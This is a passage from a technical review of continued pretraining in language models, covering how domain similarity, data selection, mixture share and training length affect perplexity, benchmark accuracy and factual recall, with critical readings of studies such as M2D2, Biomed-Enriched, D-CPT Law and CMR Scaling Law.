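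The contrast probably looks sharper than it is. Öncel and colleagues plotted only the 20 domains where perplexity changed most for each model, ten from each source, so the plots don't show results for the domains in between. Wikipedia articles and scientific papers also differ in format and style, and either difference could produce the same split.

Much of the worsening also had little to do with the subject matter. Line breaks were among the tokens whose perplexity rose most in OLMo, whatever domain it had trained on, and they are frequent enough to affect the average. Suppose they make up 5% of a text and the loss on each rises by 3, while the loss on every other token falls by 0.1. The average loss then rises by 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.055, and perplexity rises by about 6%, even though the model predicts every other token better. Training on particle physics did improve predictions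 of words such as "asymptotic" and "projections". A rise or fall in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost or gained knowledge.

### Why M2D2's own results differ

*M2D2* (Reid, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the collection, had reported gains in both kinds of domain. Training the smallest GPT-2 on each broad subject lowered average perplexity from 26.5 to 20.7 on Wikipedia (22%) and from 29.2 to 16.5 on scientific papers (43%). Scientific text brought the larger gain in both papers, but their results differ on whether Wikipedia text helped at all.

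Reid and colleagues used the same learning rate for GPT-2 as Öncel and colleagues, so learning rate can't explain the difference in their results. Reid and colleagues allowed up to a million steps and stopped when the model no longer improved on separate validation text, whereas Öncel and colleagues always stopped after one epoch. Stopping at the best point can prevent a loss but can't create a gain, because if perplexity had only risen, the best version would have been the original GPT-2, with a perplexity of 26.5. Longer training may have mattered more, since a million steps would allow many passes through the text on a Wikipedia subject.

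In the later paper's training curves, the loss on some Wikipedia domains rose even on passages that the model had trained on earlier in the same epoch. Overfitting would have lowered the loss on those passages, so the cause may be the training procedure or the formatting of the text. It is too early to conclude that familiar text is harmful in itself.

In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on the study by Öncel and colleagues, trained GPT-2 on 159 M2D2 domains. Average perplexity fell at every model size, from 27.9 to 20.4 for the smallest. This doesn't show that the Wikipedia domains improved, because 132 of the 159 domains are scientific, and the average could have fallen this much even if every Wikipedia domain got slightly worse.

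When models were trained on all the domains in sequence, perplexity on each domain just after training averaged 19.5 if similar domains followed one another and 21.0 if the order was random. Starting afresh from GPT-2 for each domain gave an average of 20.4. A model apparently benefits more from a text if it has just trained on a similar one.

### The same subject from another source

Reid and colleagues also separated a text's subject from its source. This distinction matters in medicine because PubMed, hospital notes and exams cover many of the same topics in different forms. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia's mathematics articles.

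| Further training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics | 18.3 |
| Wikipedia articles on other subjects (average) | 22.7 |
| Scientific papers on mathematics | 29.6 |

Training on articles about unrelated subjects prepared the model better than training on papers about the subject being tested, which was worse than no training. Reid and colleagues state that training on the same subject from the other source always hurt, but their figures include exceptions. For instance, training on Wikipedia's mathematics articles lowered perplexity on mathematics papers from 26.1 to 19.6.

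Overlap in frequent words was a good predictor of which domains would help each other, and this was true for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately. Reid and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 words whose predictions had changed most in each of four comparisons between models. In every comparison, at least two thirds were general words rather than domain-specific terms, which suggests why the benefit doesn't amount to knowledge of the domain.

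### Predicting gains from similarity

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, tested the link between similarity and gains more systematically. They continued BERT's pretraining on seven small corpora, including film reviews, tweets, news and 1.8 million words of medical abstracts, and tested every resulting model on nine classification tasks. For each task, they then kept the model's weights fixed, computed an embedding for each text and trained a simple classifier on 100 to 1,000 labelled embeddings. The classifier's performance measured how useful the embeddings were for the task.

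They measured similarity in two ways. N-gram coverage is the share of the short word sequences (n-grams) in the task's text that also occur in the training corpus:

coverage = |N_task ∩ N_corpus| / |N_task|.

The other measure, expected L1-accuracy, compares how frequent each sequence is in the two texts:

E = 1 − Σ P_task(n) · |P_task(n) − P_corpus(n)|.

Across all nine tasks, the rank correlation between similarity and the classifier's improvement was 0.74 when similarity was measured by coverage and 0.57 when it was measured by frequency. Two other tests of the embeddings gave correlations between 0.55 and 0.96, some on binary tasks only. When the corpus and the task came from different sources, continued pretraining sometimes made the embeddings worse.

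The correlation with coverage may partly reflect the amount of text, because the corpora ranged from 56,000 to 100 million words and a larger corpus contains more sequences of every kind. The frequency measure avoids most of this problem but gives the greatest weight to common phrases. Both correlations concern sorting texts into categories, so, like Gururangan and colleagues' results, they do not test knowledge of facts.

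Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, came closer to testing knowledge, and they kept the amount of text fixed. Their measure is the cross-entropy between word frequencies in the test, Q, and in the training text, P:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w).

A lower value means that the training text uses the test's words more often. Models were trained from scratch on 70 billion tokens, either from random documents in a web collection or from the 20% of documents that best matched seven chosen tests, which included school science exams. With documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the model with 1.34 billion weights scored 61.9% on the chosen tests when trained on the matched documents and 59.1% when trained on random ones. On four other tests it scored 43.4% and 42.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

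Kim and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit because the selection used the words of the tests themselves. They also note that their measure does not capture which facts occur together. The selected documents may have stated more of the tested facts, or may only have made the right answers sound more natural.

### Similarity and factual recall

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested recall directly, using 36 documents published after the training data for the OLMo-2 models ended: 12 medical case reports, 12 computer science papers and 12 court opinions. GPT-5-mini rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The researchers then trained OLMo-2 for 100 steps on the originals, paraphrases or these explanations. Every run also included general text and used the same number of tokens about the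 documents. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on facts that the originals state.

| Text about the documents | Log probability of the exact phrase | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.3 | 34.3 |
| Originals | −10.0 | 37.2 |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.3 | 37.5 |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | −9.6 | 40.3 |
| Explanations only | −12.0 | 42.3 |

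The explanations contained the tested phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases did, but they produced the highest multiple-choice accuracy. Their five-point lead over the originals on 4,515 questions is well beyond chance. On the fill-in-the-blank test, which rewards the exact phrase, explanations alone did worst of the four. Similar wording therefore helped a model complete a sentence from the source more than it helped the model recognise the fact.

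Lee, Huang and colleagues also tried related text that isn't about the documents themselves, such as the papers and rulings they cite, or textbook chapters on the concepts they assume. For the same number of tokens, neither consistently did better than paraphrases. The textbooks helped more with questions that require inference, while the cited works helped more with stated facts and contained the tested phrases about twice as often. The case reports had no cited works, so the results for cited works come only from computing and law.

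Novelty to the model is harder to measure. One common method uses the base model's perplexity. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) assumes that a document with high perplexity is more likely to contain knowledge the model lacks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on PubMed abstracts and PMC articles in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10 billion tokens of text chosen for low perplexity, for high perplexity, or with no preference for either.

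| Medical text | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | MMLU, all subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Low perplexity (familiar) | 60.0 | 55.8 | 63.2 |
| Random | 60.8 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| High perplexity (unfamiliar) | 62.0 | 57.8 | 60.0 |

The margins of error are 1.4 points for MedQA and 0.8 for MedMCQA, about as large as most of the differences. But the order was the same on PubMedQA and on both medical tests of a smaller model, TinyLlama. Training on unfamiliar text seems to add slightly more medical knowledge and to damage general knowledge more. Perplexity is a crude measure of novelty, because a garbled table or a list of references can also be hard to predict.

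Zhao, Liu and colleagues then tried selecting documents by which weights they would change. For each weight θᵢ, they estimated the Fisher information, the average of (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)² over general text, where ℓ is the loss. A high value means that the weight is sensitive, so general predictions depend strongly on it. Their method scores documents by their effects on sensitive and insensitive weights, and avoids choosing many documents with the same effect. With the same number of tokens, the model reached 65.5% on MedQA and 60.5% on MedMCQA, and kept 65.0% on MMLU.

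In TinyLlama, removing the part of the score that emphasises insensitive weights cut the average medical gain from 5.5 points to 0.8. That fits the idea that the useful documents teach the model something it isn't already using its weights for. Only the method's developers have tested it, and they didn't count how many exam answers appear in the selected documents.

### Close to the test and new to the model

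Gururangan and colleagues found that continued pretraining helps when the text is similar to the test, while Öncel and colleagues found that it can hurt when the text is similar to the original training text. The RoBERTa scores allow a rough comparison of both kinds of similarity at once. Each cell in the table averages four changes in F1 from RoBERTa's original scores.

| Text for further training | Relevant to the task | Irrelevant to the task |
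|---|---|---|
| Far from RoBERTa's original text (biomedical, computing) | +4.7 | −2.9 |
| Close to RoBERTa's original text (news, reviews) | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Training on unfamiliar text raised scores when the text matched the task and lowered them when it didn't, while training on familiar text changed them little. The averages depend heavily on the citation and partisan news tasks, and RoBERTa already scored about 94 or 95 on two of the others, which left little room for news or reviews to help. Still, the M2D2 results show the same order, with larger gains on scientific papers than on Wikipedia.

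*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) combines the two kinds of similarity in one quantity, which it compares with gains in coding and mathematics:

proximity advantage = distance(original text, target) − distance(added text, target).

The value is large only if the added text is close to the target and the original text was not. If both are equally close, the value is zero, however relevant the added text is. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a related pattern for domain text included in a model's original pretraining. The advantage of including it was largest when the rest of the pretraining text contained little of that domain.

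For factual recall, both conditions have to hold for the fact itself. An abstract on a newly approved drug may have nearly the same vocabulary and embedding as thousands that the base model has already trained on, yet state a fact that none of them contains. It would score as familiar on every measure of distance. Hospital notes are the opposite, because their style is unfamiliar to most models but they seldom state general facts. ClinicalBERT lost recall on MedLAMA after training on such notes, as expected from the upper right cell of the table.

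## Studies that vary both the choice of text and the amount

Comparing the effects of text choice and amount of training directly would require researchers to train copies of one model on several corpora, save each copy at several lengths, and test it on facts known to be in or missing from each corpus. None of the six studies below does all of this. They vary the text and the amount of training in different combinations, but they measure exam accuracy, performance after fine-tuning, or loss rather than recall of facts from the corpus.

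### Selected paragraphs from PubMed Central

In *Biomed-Enriched*, Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) kept the number of tokens fixed and changed which parts of PubMed Central the model trained on. They split about 4.5 million articles into 133 million paragraphs. A large Llama model rated 400,000 of these for educational value from 1 to 5 and labelled them as clinical, biomedical or other. They then trained a small classifier on these annotations to rate and label the rest.

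They then continued pretraining OLMo2-7B for 33.6 billion tokens on each version of the text. The educational version drops paragraphs rated below 3. The clinical version includes every mainly clinical article ten times, and another version does the same for articles that describe a patient's case. The combined version applies the educational filter, repeats clinical and French articles, and puts each paragraph's labels in front of it. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in percent.

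| Training text | MedQA | MedMCQA | College biology | Professional medicine | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 41.1 | 69.4 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| All articles | 44.9 | 41.9 | 70.8 | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| Educational paragraphs | 45.6 | 43.1 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| Clinical articles repeated | 42.0 | 39.4 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 58.7 |
| Patient cases repeated | 42.1 | 39.5 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 |
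| Combined | 47.2 | 42.8 | 68.1 | 61.4 | 61.1 |

The combined version matched the full collection's performance after about a third of the tokens, or roughly 11 billion. Touchent and colleagues don't report how many tokens the other versions needed to match it. Neither the educational version nor the two clinical ones finished with a higher average than the full collection.

The figure of a third is sensitive to small errors because training on the full collection raised the average by only 1.3 points over the whole run. If that rise was steady, an error of half a point in either curve would move the crossing point by about 13 billion tokens.

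Of the 7,045 questions in the nine tests, the model trained on the full collection answered 48 more correctly than the base model, and switching to the combined version added another 75. By this count, better selection helped more than training on 33.6 billion tokens of unselected articles. The averages in the table suggest the opposite (0.7 points for selection, 1.3 for the unselected articles), because they give 100 genetics questions the same weight as 4,183 from MedMCQA. Either gain could be due to chance, which could produce a gap of about 80 answers if two models disagree on about a quarter of the questions.

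Selecting text also lowered some scores. Every version in the table did worse than the full collection on college biology, although the combined version did so by only four questions out of 144. Repeating clinical articles lowered scores more. Compared with the full collection, the model answered 37 fewer questions correctly on MedQA and 107 fewer on MedMCQA, but 11 more on professional medicine. The loss on MedMCQA is well beyond chance. The gain on professional medicine is not, though it appeared early in training and persisted.

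Touchent and colleagues attribute that gain to better clinical reasoning. But the MedQA score fell, even though most of its questions are also about patients. One possible reason for the losses is that when the number of tokens is fixed, including ten copies of some articles leaves less room for others, so the model sees fewer facts more often. Case descriptions, like hospital notes, may also never state the general rule.

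### A small corpus written from a medical knowledge base

Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, generated a corpus instead of choosing articles. They built it from UMLS, the collection of medical vocabularies that supplied part of BioLAMA. For each concept, the text lists its names, type, definitions and relations to other concepts, in clipped sentences such as "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus." Almost every line is an explicit statement, so the corpus contains far more of them for its length than an abstract does.

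The corpus has about 100 million words. The comparison model, BioBERT, continued pretraining from BERT on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts, about 45 times as many.

The difference in training length is larger still. The UMLS run made one pass over its corpus, with 512 passages of up to 512 tokens in each step. If a word averages 1.5 tokens, the corpus has 150 million tokens and the run took about 570 steps. BioBERT's 200,000 steps on PubMed covered nearly 20 billion tokens, about 130 times as many, in up to four epochs. Because the runs differed in both steps and epochs, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text's density from the effect of the amount of training. The imbalance favours BioBERT, however, which makes any success of the UMLS corpus more impressive.

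Klila and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on six tasks and averaged the results of five runs. The first two tasks in the table are question answering. The other four are finding the elements of a clinical trial, classifying drug interactions, rating the similarity of sentences and classifying abstracts about cancer.

| Task | BERT | BERT after UMLS | BioBERT | BioBERT after UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
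| PubMedQA | 50.7 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 54.2 |
| BioASQ | 66.6 | 71.6 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Trial elements | 72.0 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Drug interactions | 78.0 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 82.3 | 82.5 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Cancer abstracts | 80.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

The UMLS text closed 38% of the gap between BERT and BioBERT on BioASQ and less than 20% on each of the four tasks that are not question answering. These scores support a weaker claim than Klila and colleagues' conclusion that this small corpus closes much of the gap. On PubMedQA, BERT trained on the UMLS text overtook BioBERT, but by only 0.2 points, or one question out of 500. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 55% on that test, more than any of the four models did.

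The five-point gain on BioASQ is the best evidence that the corpus helped. It amounts to only seven questions out of 140, but scores varied by about one point between runs, and the gain is good for 570 steps of training.

BioBERT gained little from the same text. Its scores rose on some tasks and fell on others, with the largest drop, four points, on BioASQ. Klila and colleagues suggest that 100 million words are too few to add much to a model already trained on billions. That would explain a lack of improvement but not a drop of this size. The text's clipped sentences may also have made BioBERT worse at handling the ordinary prose of the test questions.

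The corpus may contain fewer useful medical facts than its size suggests, because many UMLS relations describe how vocabularies are organised. Klila and colleagues also built a system that looks up relations in UMLS when it answers a question. In their example, the lookup changes Llama 3's answer to "yes" on whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis. The supporting path runs from ibudilast to "CTRP Terminology" to multiple sclerosis, which shows only that both terms belong to the same vocabulary.

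None of the six tasks tests recall directly, since even the two question sets supply a passage to read. MedLAMA, which consists of UMLS relations, would have tested more directly whether BERT could recall what it had trained on.

### Domain text mixed into the original pretraining

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) varies the most factors: overlap with the general text, the size of the domain dataset and the amount of computation. Its results apply only indirectly to continued pretraining, because the researchers mixed domain text into the original pretraining, which someone who starts from a released model can't do.

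They trained models of OLMo's design with about a billion weights on 200 billion tokens. A small share came from one of three domain datasets (chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs), each with about 300 million tokens. The number of passes over a dataset is

passes = share × total tokens / dataset size,

so a share of 5% gives 0.05 × 200 billion / 300 million, or about 33. Every model then trained on the domain dataset alone, with early stopping based on the loss on unseen domain text. The comparison models had only this last stage, which resembles continued pretraining. The table shows what the early mixing added.

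| Domain | Reduction in loss | Saving in general pretraining | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer tokens | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer tokens | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer tokens | 23% |

The middle column shows how much longer pretraining would have to run to match the benefit of including the domain text early. For music, the figure is 75%.

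Mixing in domain text helped less when the general text overlapped more with the domain. The researchers tested this on English-to-Japanese translation by varying how much ordinary Japanese the general text contained. When they cut the Japanese from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of mixing in translated sentence pairs rose from about 2% to 5%. This agrees with the evidence that domain text helps more when it is new to the model. Similarity measures were less reliable across the three real domains, where different measures identified different domains as closest to the general text. Only the comparison models' loss after fine-tuning put the domains in the right order.

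The effect of dataset size depended on how often the model repeated the text. With 300 million tokens of music, early mixing kept helping until the end of the 200-billion-token run. With 30 million or 3 million, the benefit shrank after 120 billion tokens of training, and early mixing could even become harmful, because the model overfitted.

For the 30-million-token dataset, adding the music late, as 1% of the last 20 billion tokens, worked better than adding it as 0.1% of the whole run. Both schedules give 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes, but the late passes were only 3 billion tokens apart instead of 30 billion. The result therefore fits the evidence that models lose part of what they learn between exposures. The 3-million-token dataset still led to overfitting when added late, after about 67 passes.

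The best share of domain text also fell in longer runs. For the 300-million-token music dataset, 10% gave the lowest loss in runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, but the loss at that share began to rise after about 50 billion, or 17 passes through the dataset. A share of 5% then did best until about 240 billion tokens, or 40 passes, after which 2% was better. The number of passes alone therefore does not determine when repetition becomes harmful, since the dataset could be repeated more times without harm when more general text came between passes.

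The researchers mainly measured loss. Early mixing also raised accuracy by up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics problems and up to 4 points on music theory, but these tests depend more on skills and general theory than on particular facts in the datasets.

### A formula for the share and the number of tokens

Several teams have fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from the share of domain text and the length of training. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, proposed

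L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B · r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ.

L is the loss on unseen text of the target kind, for example medical text. N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens in the further training, and r is the share of those tokens from the target kind of text. E is the part of the loss that changing N, D or r can't remove. The researchers estimate the values of the other letters from experiments, including ε, a small number that keeps the last term finite when r is zero.

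They fitted the formula separately to six domains, using Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, nine mixtures and up to 26 billion tokens. The formula fitted the domain loss well overall. The fit was weakest in medicine, the only domain with Chinese text, where the formula still explained 96% of the variation.

The third term shows how the choice of text and the amount interact. Doubling the number of tokens lowers the loss by

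(1 − 2^−β) · B · r^η/D^β.

The benefit of doubling the tokens is proportional to r^η, where r is the share of the text that is relevant. Que and colleagues require η to be greater than 1, so doubling the share more than doubles this benefit. Under the formula, longer training has no benefit if none of the text is relevant.

Their measurements were less favourable. In one experiment, longer training raised the loss on the target text when that text made up 5% of the mixture or less. This is consistent with irrelevant text often harming RoBERTa.

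### Doubling the share compared with doubling the tokens

Que and colleagues do not print their fitted values, but Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, do. They trained models with 460 million to 3.1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and computer code, and then for 20 billion more on mixtures of general and financial text. They fitted a separate curve for each model and share:

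change in loss = a · T^s + b,

where T is the amount of further training in units of 200 million tokens, and a, s and b are fitted values. For the smallest model and a share of 25%, the change is 24.62425 · T^−0.0019 − 24.77263. That gives −0.331 after 10 billion tokens (T = 50) and −0.363 after 20 billion (T = 100), so doubling the tokens lowered the loss by 0.032.

The next table applies the same calculation to other shares. The losses after 20 billion tokens are measured, and those after 10 billion come from the fitted curves. The learning rate stayed constant after a short rise, so the halfway point of a long run reasonably approximates the end of a run half as long.

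| Share of financial text | Loss after 10 billion tokens | Loss after 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.588 | 1.556 |
| 50% | 1.548 | 1.512 |
| 100% | 1.504 | 1.463 |

Starting from a 25% share and 10 billion tokens, doubling the share lowers the loss by 0.040, and doubling the tokens lowers it by 0.032. Doubling the share requires no extra computation. For the 3.1-billion-weight model, raising the share from 25% to 50% lowers the loss after 20 billion tokens by 0.034, and training on 20 billion tokens instead of 10 billion at a 25% share lowers it by 0.026.

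Both changes double the amount of financial text, from 2.5 billion tokens to 5 billion, which is probably why their effects are so similar. The additional general text worsens the result by the remaining 0.008. In this experiment, raising the share of domain text has an effect mostly because it raises the amount.

An experiment by Que and colleagues suggests the same. They mixed 5 billion tokens of music text with varying amounts of general text. The loss was 0.731 when music made up 73% of about 7 billion total tokens, and 0.749 when it made up 20% of 25 billion. The longer run did slightly worse because all the additional text was general. A music share of 80% gave a loss of 0.740, so a little general text seems to help, though differences this small may be partly noise.

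The two formulas imply different strengths of interaction between share and length. In the financial experiment, the last doubling of the tokens lowered the smallest model's loss by 0.029 at a share of 12.5% and by 0.041 at 100%, a ratio of 1.4. With η above 1, the formula from *D-CPT Law* gives a ratio of more than 8. The studies used different models and domains, but the 1.4 comes from curves fitted separately to each share, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about η. A modest interaction seems more likely, at least within this range.

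All these formulas predict loss, not the number of facts a model recalls. Gu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests of other abilities. In their example, doubling the share lowers perplexity by about 4% and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 3%, but a model could achieve reductions of that size by learning style alone. The formulas also have no term for fact coverage, even though a corpus that repeats ten familiar facts can have the same share and number of tokens as one that states ten thousand rare ones.

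### The distance between new and original text

Raising the share of domain text makes the model worse at general text. Gu, Yang and colleagues define the critical mixture ratio as the largest share of domain text that keeps this decline within a set limit and lets the loss on general text level off or fall by the end of training. After 20 billion tokens, the ratio was 29.8% for the smallest model and 47.8% for the largest, so larger models could train on a higher share of domain text.

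The critical ratio was higher for text closer to the original training text. Academic papers made up about 10% of that text, and financial documents made up less. For the smallest model, the critical ratio was 36.7% for papers and 29.8% for financial documents. Over 20 billion tokens, the model could therefore train on 7.3 billion tokens of papers or 6 billion tokens of financial documents.

Their formula for the ratio allows a comparison with training length. For financial text and the smallest model, it is

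critical ratio = 0.2252 · T^0.2694 − 0.4814.

At T = 100 (20 billion tokens) this gives 29.8%, and at T = 200 it gives 45.8%. Doubling the tokens raises the ratio by 16 percentage points, while switching from finance to papers raises it by 7. A run on financial text would need about 27 billion tokens to reach the ratio for papers. The figures for T = 200 and 27 billion tokens are extrapolated, since the experiment stopped at 20 billion tokens. Two domains are also too few to separate the effect of distance from that of other differences between papers and financial news.

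The ratio measures how much domain text a model can safely be trained on, not how much it learns from that text. Papers may be easier to add because the model has already learned more of their content.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, followed the effect of distance through whole training runs. They started from the loss a model would have had if it had continued on its original text, and added a term for the change of text:

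shift = B · (1 − (1 + E · S)^−β).

S is the sum of the learning rates over the steps of further training, and B, E and β are fitted values, unrelated to those in *D-CPT Law*. The shift is zero at the start and approaches B as training continues. It raises the loss on general text and lowers the loss on domain text. Text less similar to the model's original web text produced a sharper shift, and legal documents changed the loss faster than a collection closer to that web text. The shift was about the same whichever checkpoint the training started from.

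Doubling S always increases the shift by less than a factor of two. With invented values of E · S = 1 and β = 0.5, the shift is 29% of its maximum, and doubling S raises it to 42%. If a more distant text doubled B, the shift would double without any extra training. These examples show only how the formula behaves, because Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the effect of distance comes through B and how much through E.

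When training length is measured by S instead of the number of tokens, doubling the steps and halving the learning rate leaves it unchanged. BioMistral was trained on fewer tokens than Meditron-7B, and because its learning rate was low, the relative difference in S is probably even larger.

Wang and colleagues found that the loss falls quickly when the learning rate does, even if the text stays the same. Part of any late improvement in a run with a falling learning rate may therefore come from the schedule, which is another reason for caution about measures such as c90. They also found that models whose learning rate had not yet fallen far in the original pretraining reached a lower domain loss after continued pretraining, and they recommend that developers release such versions.
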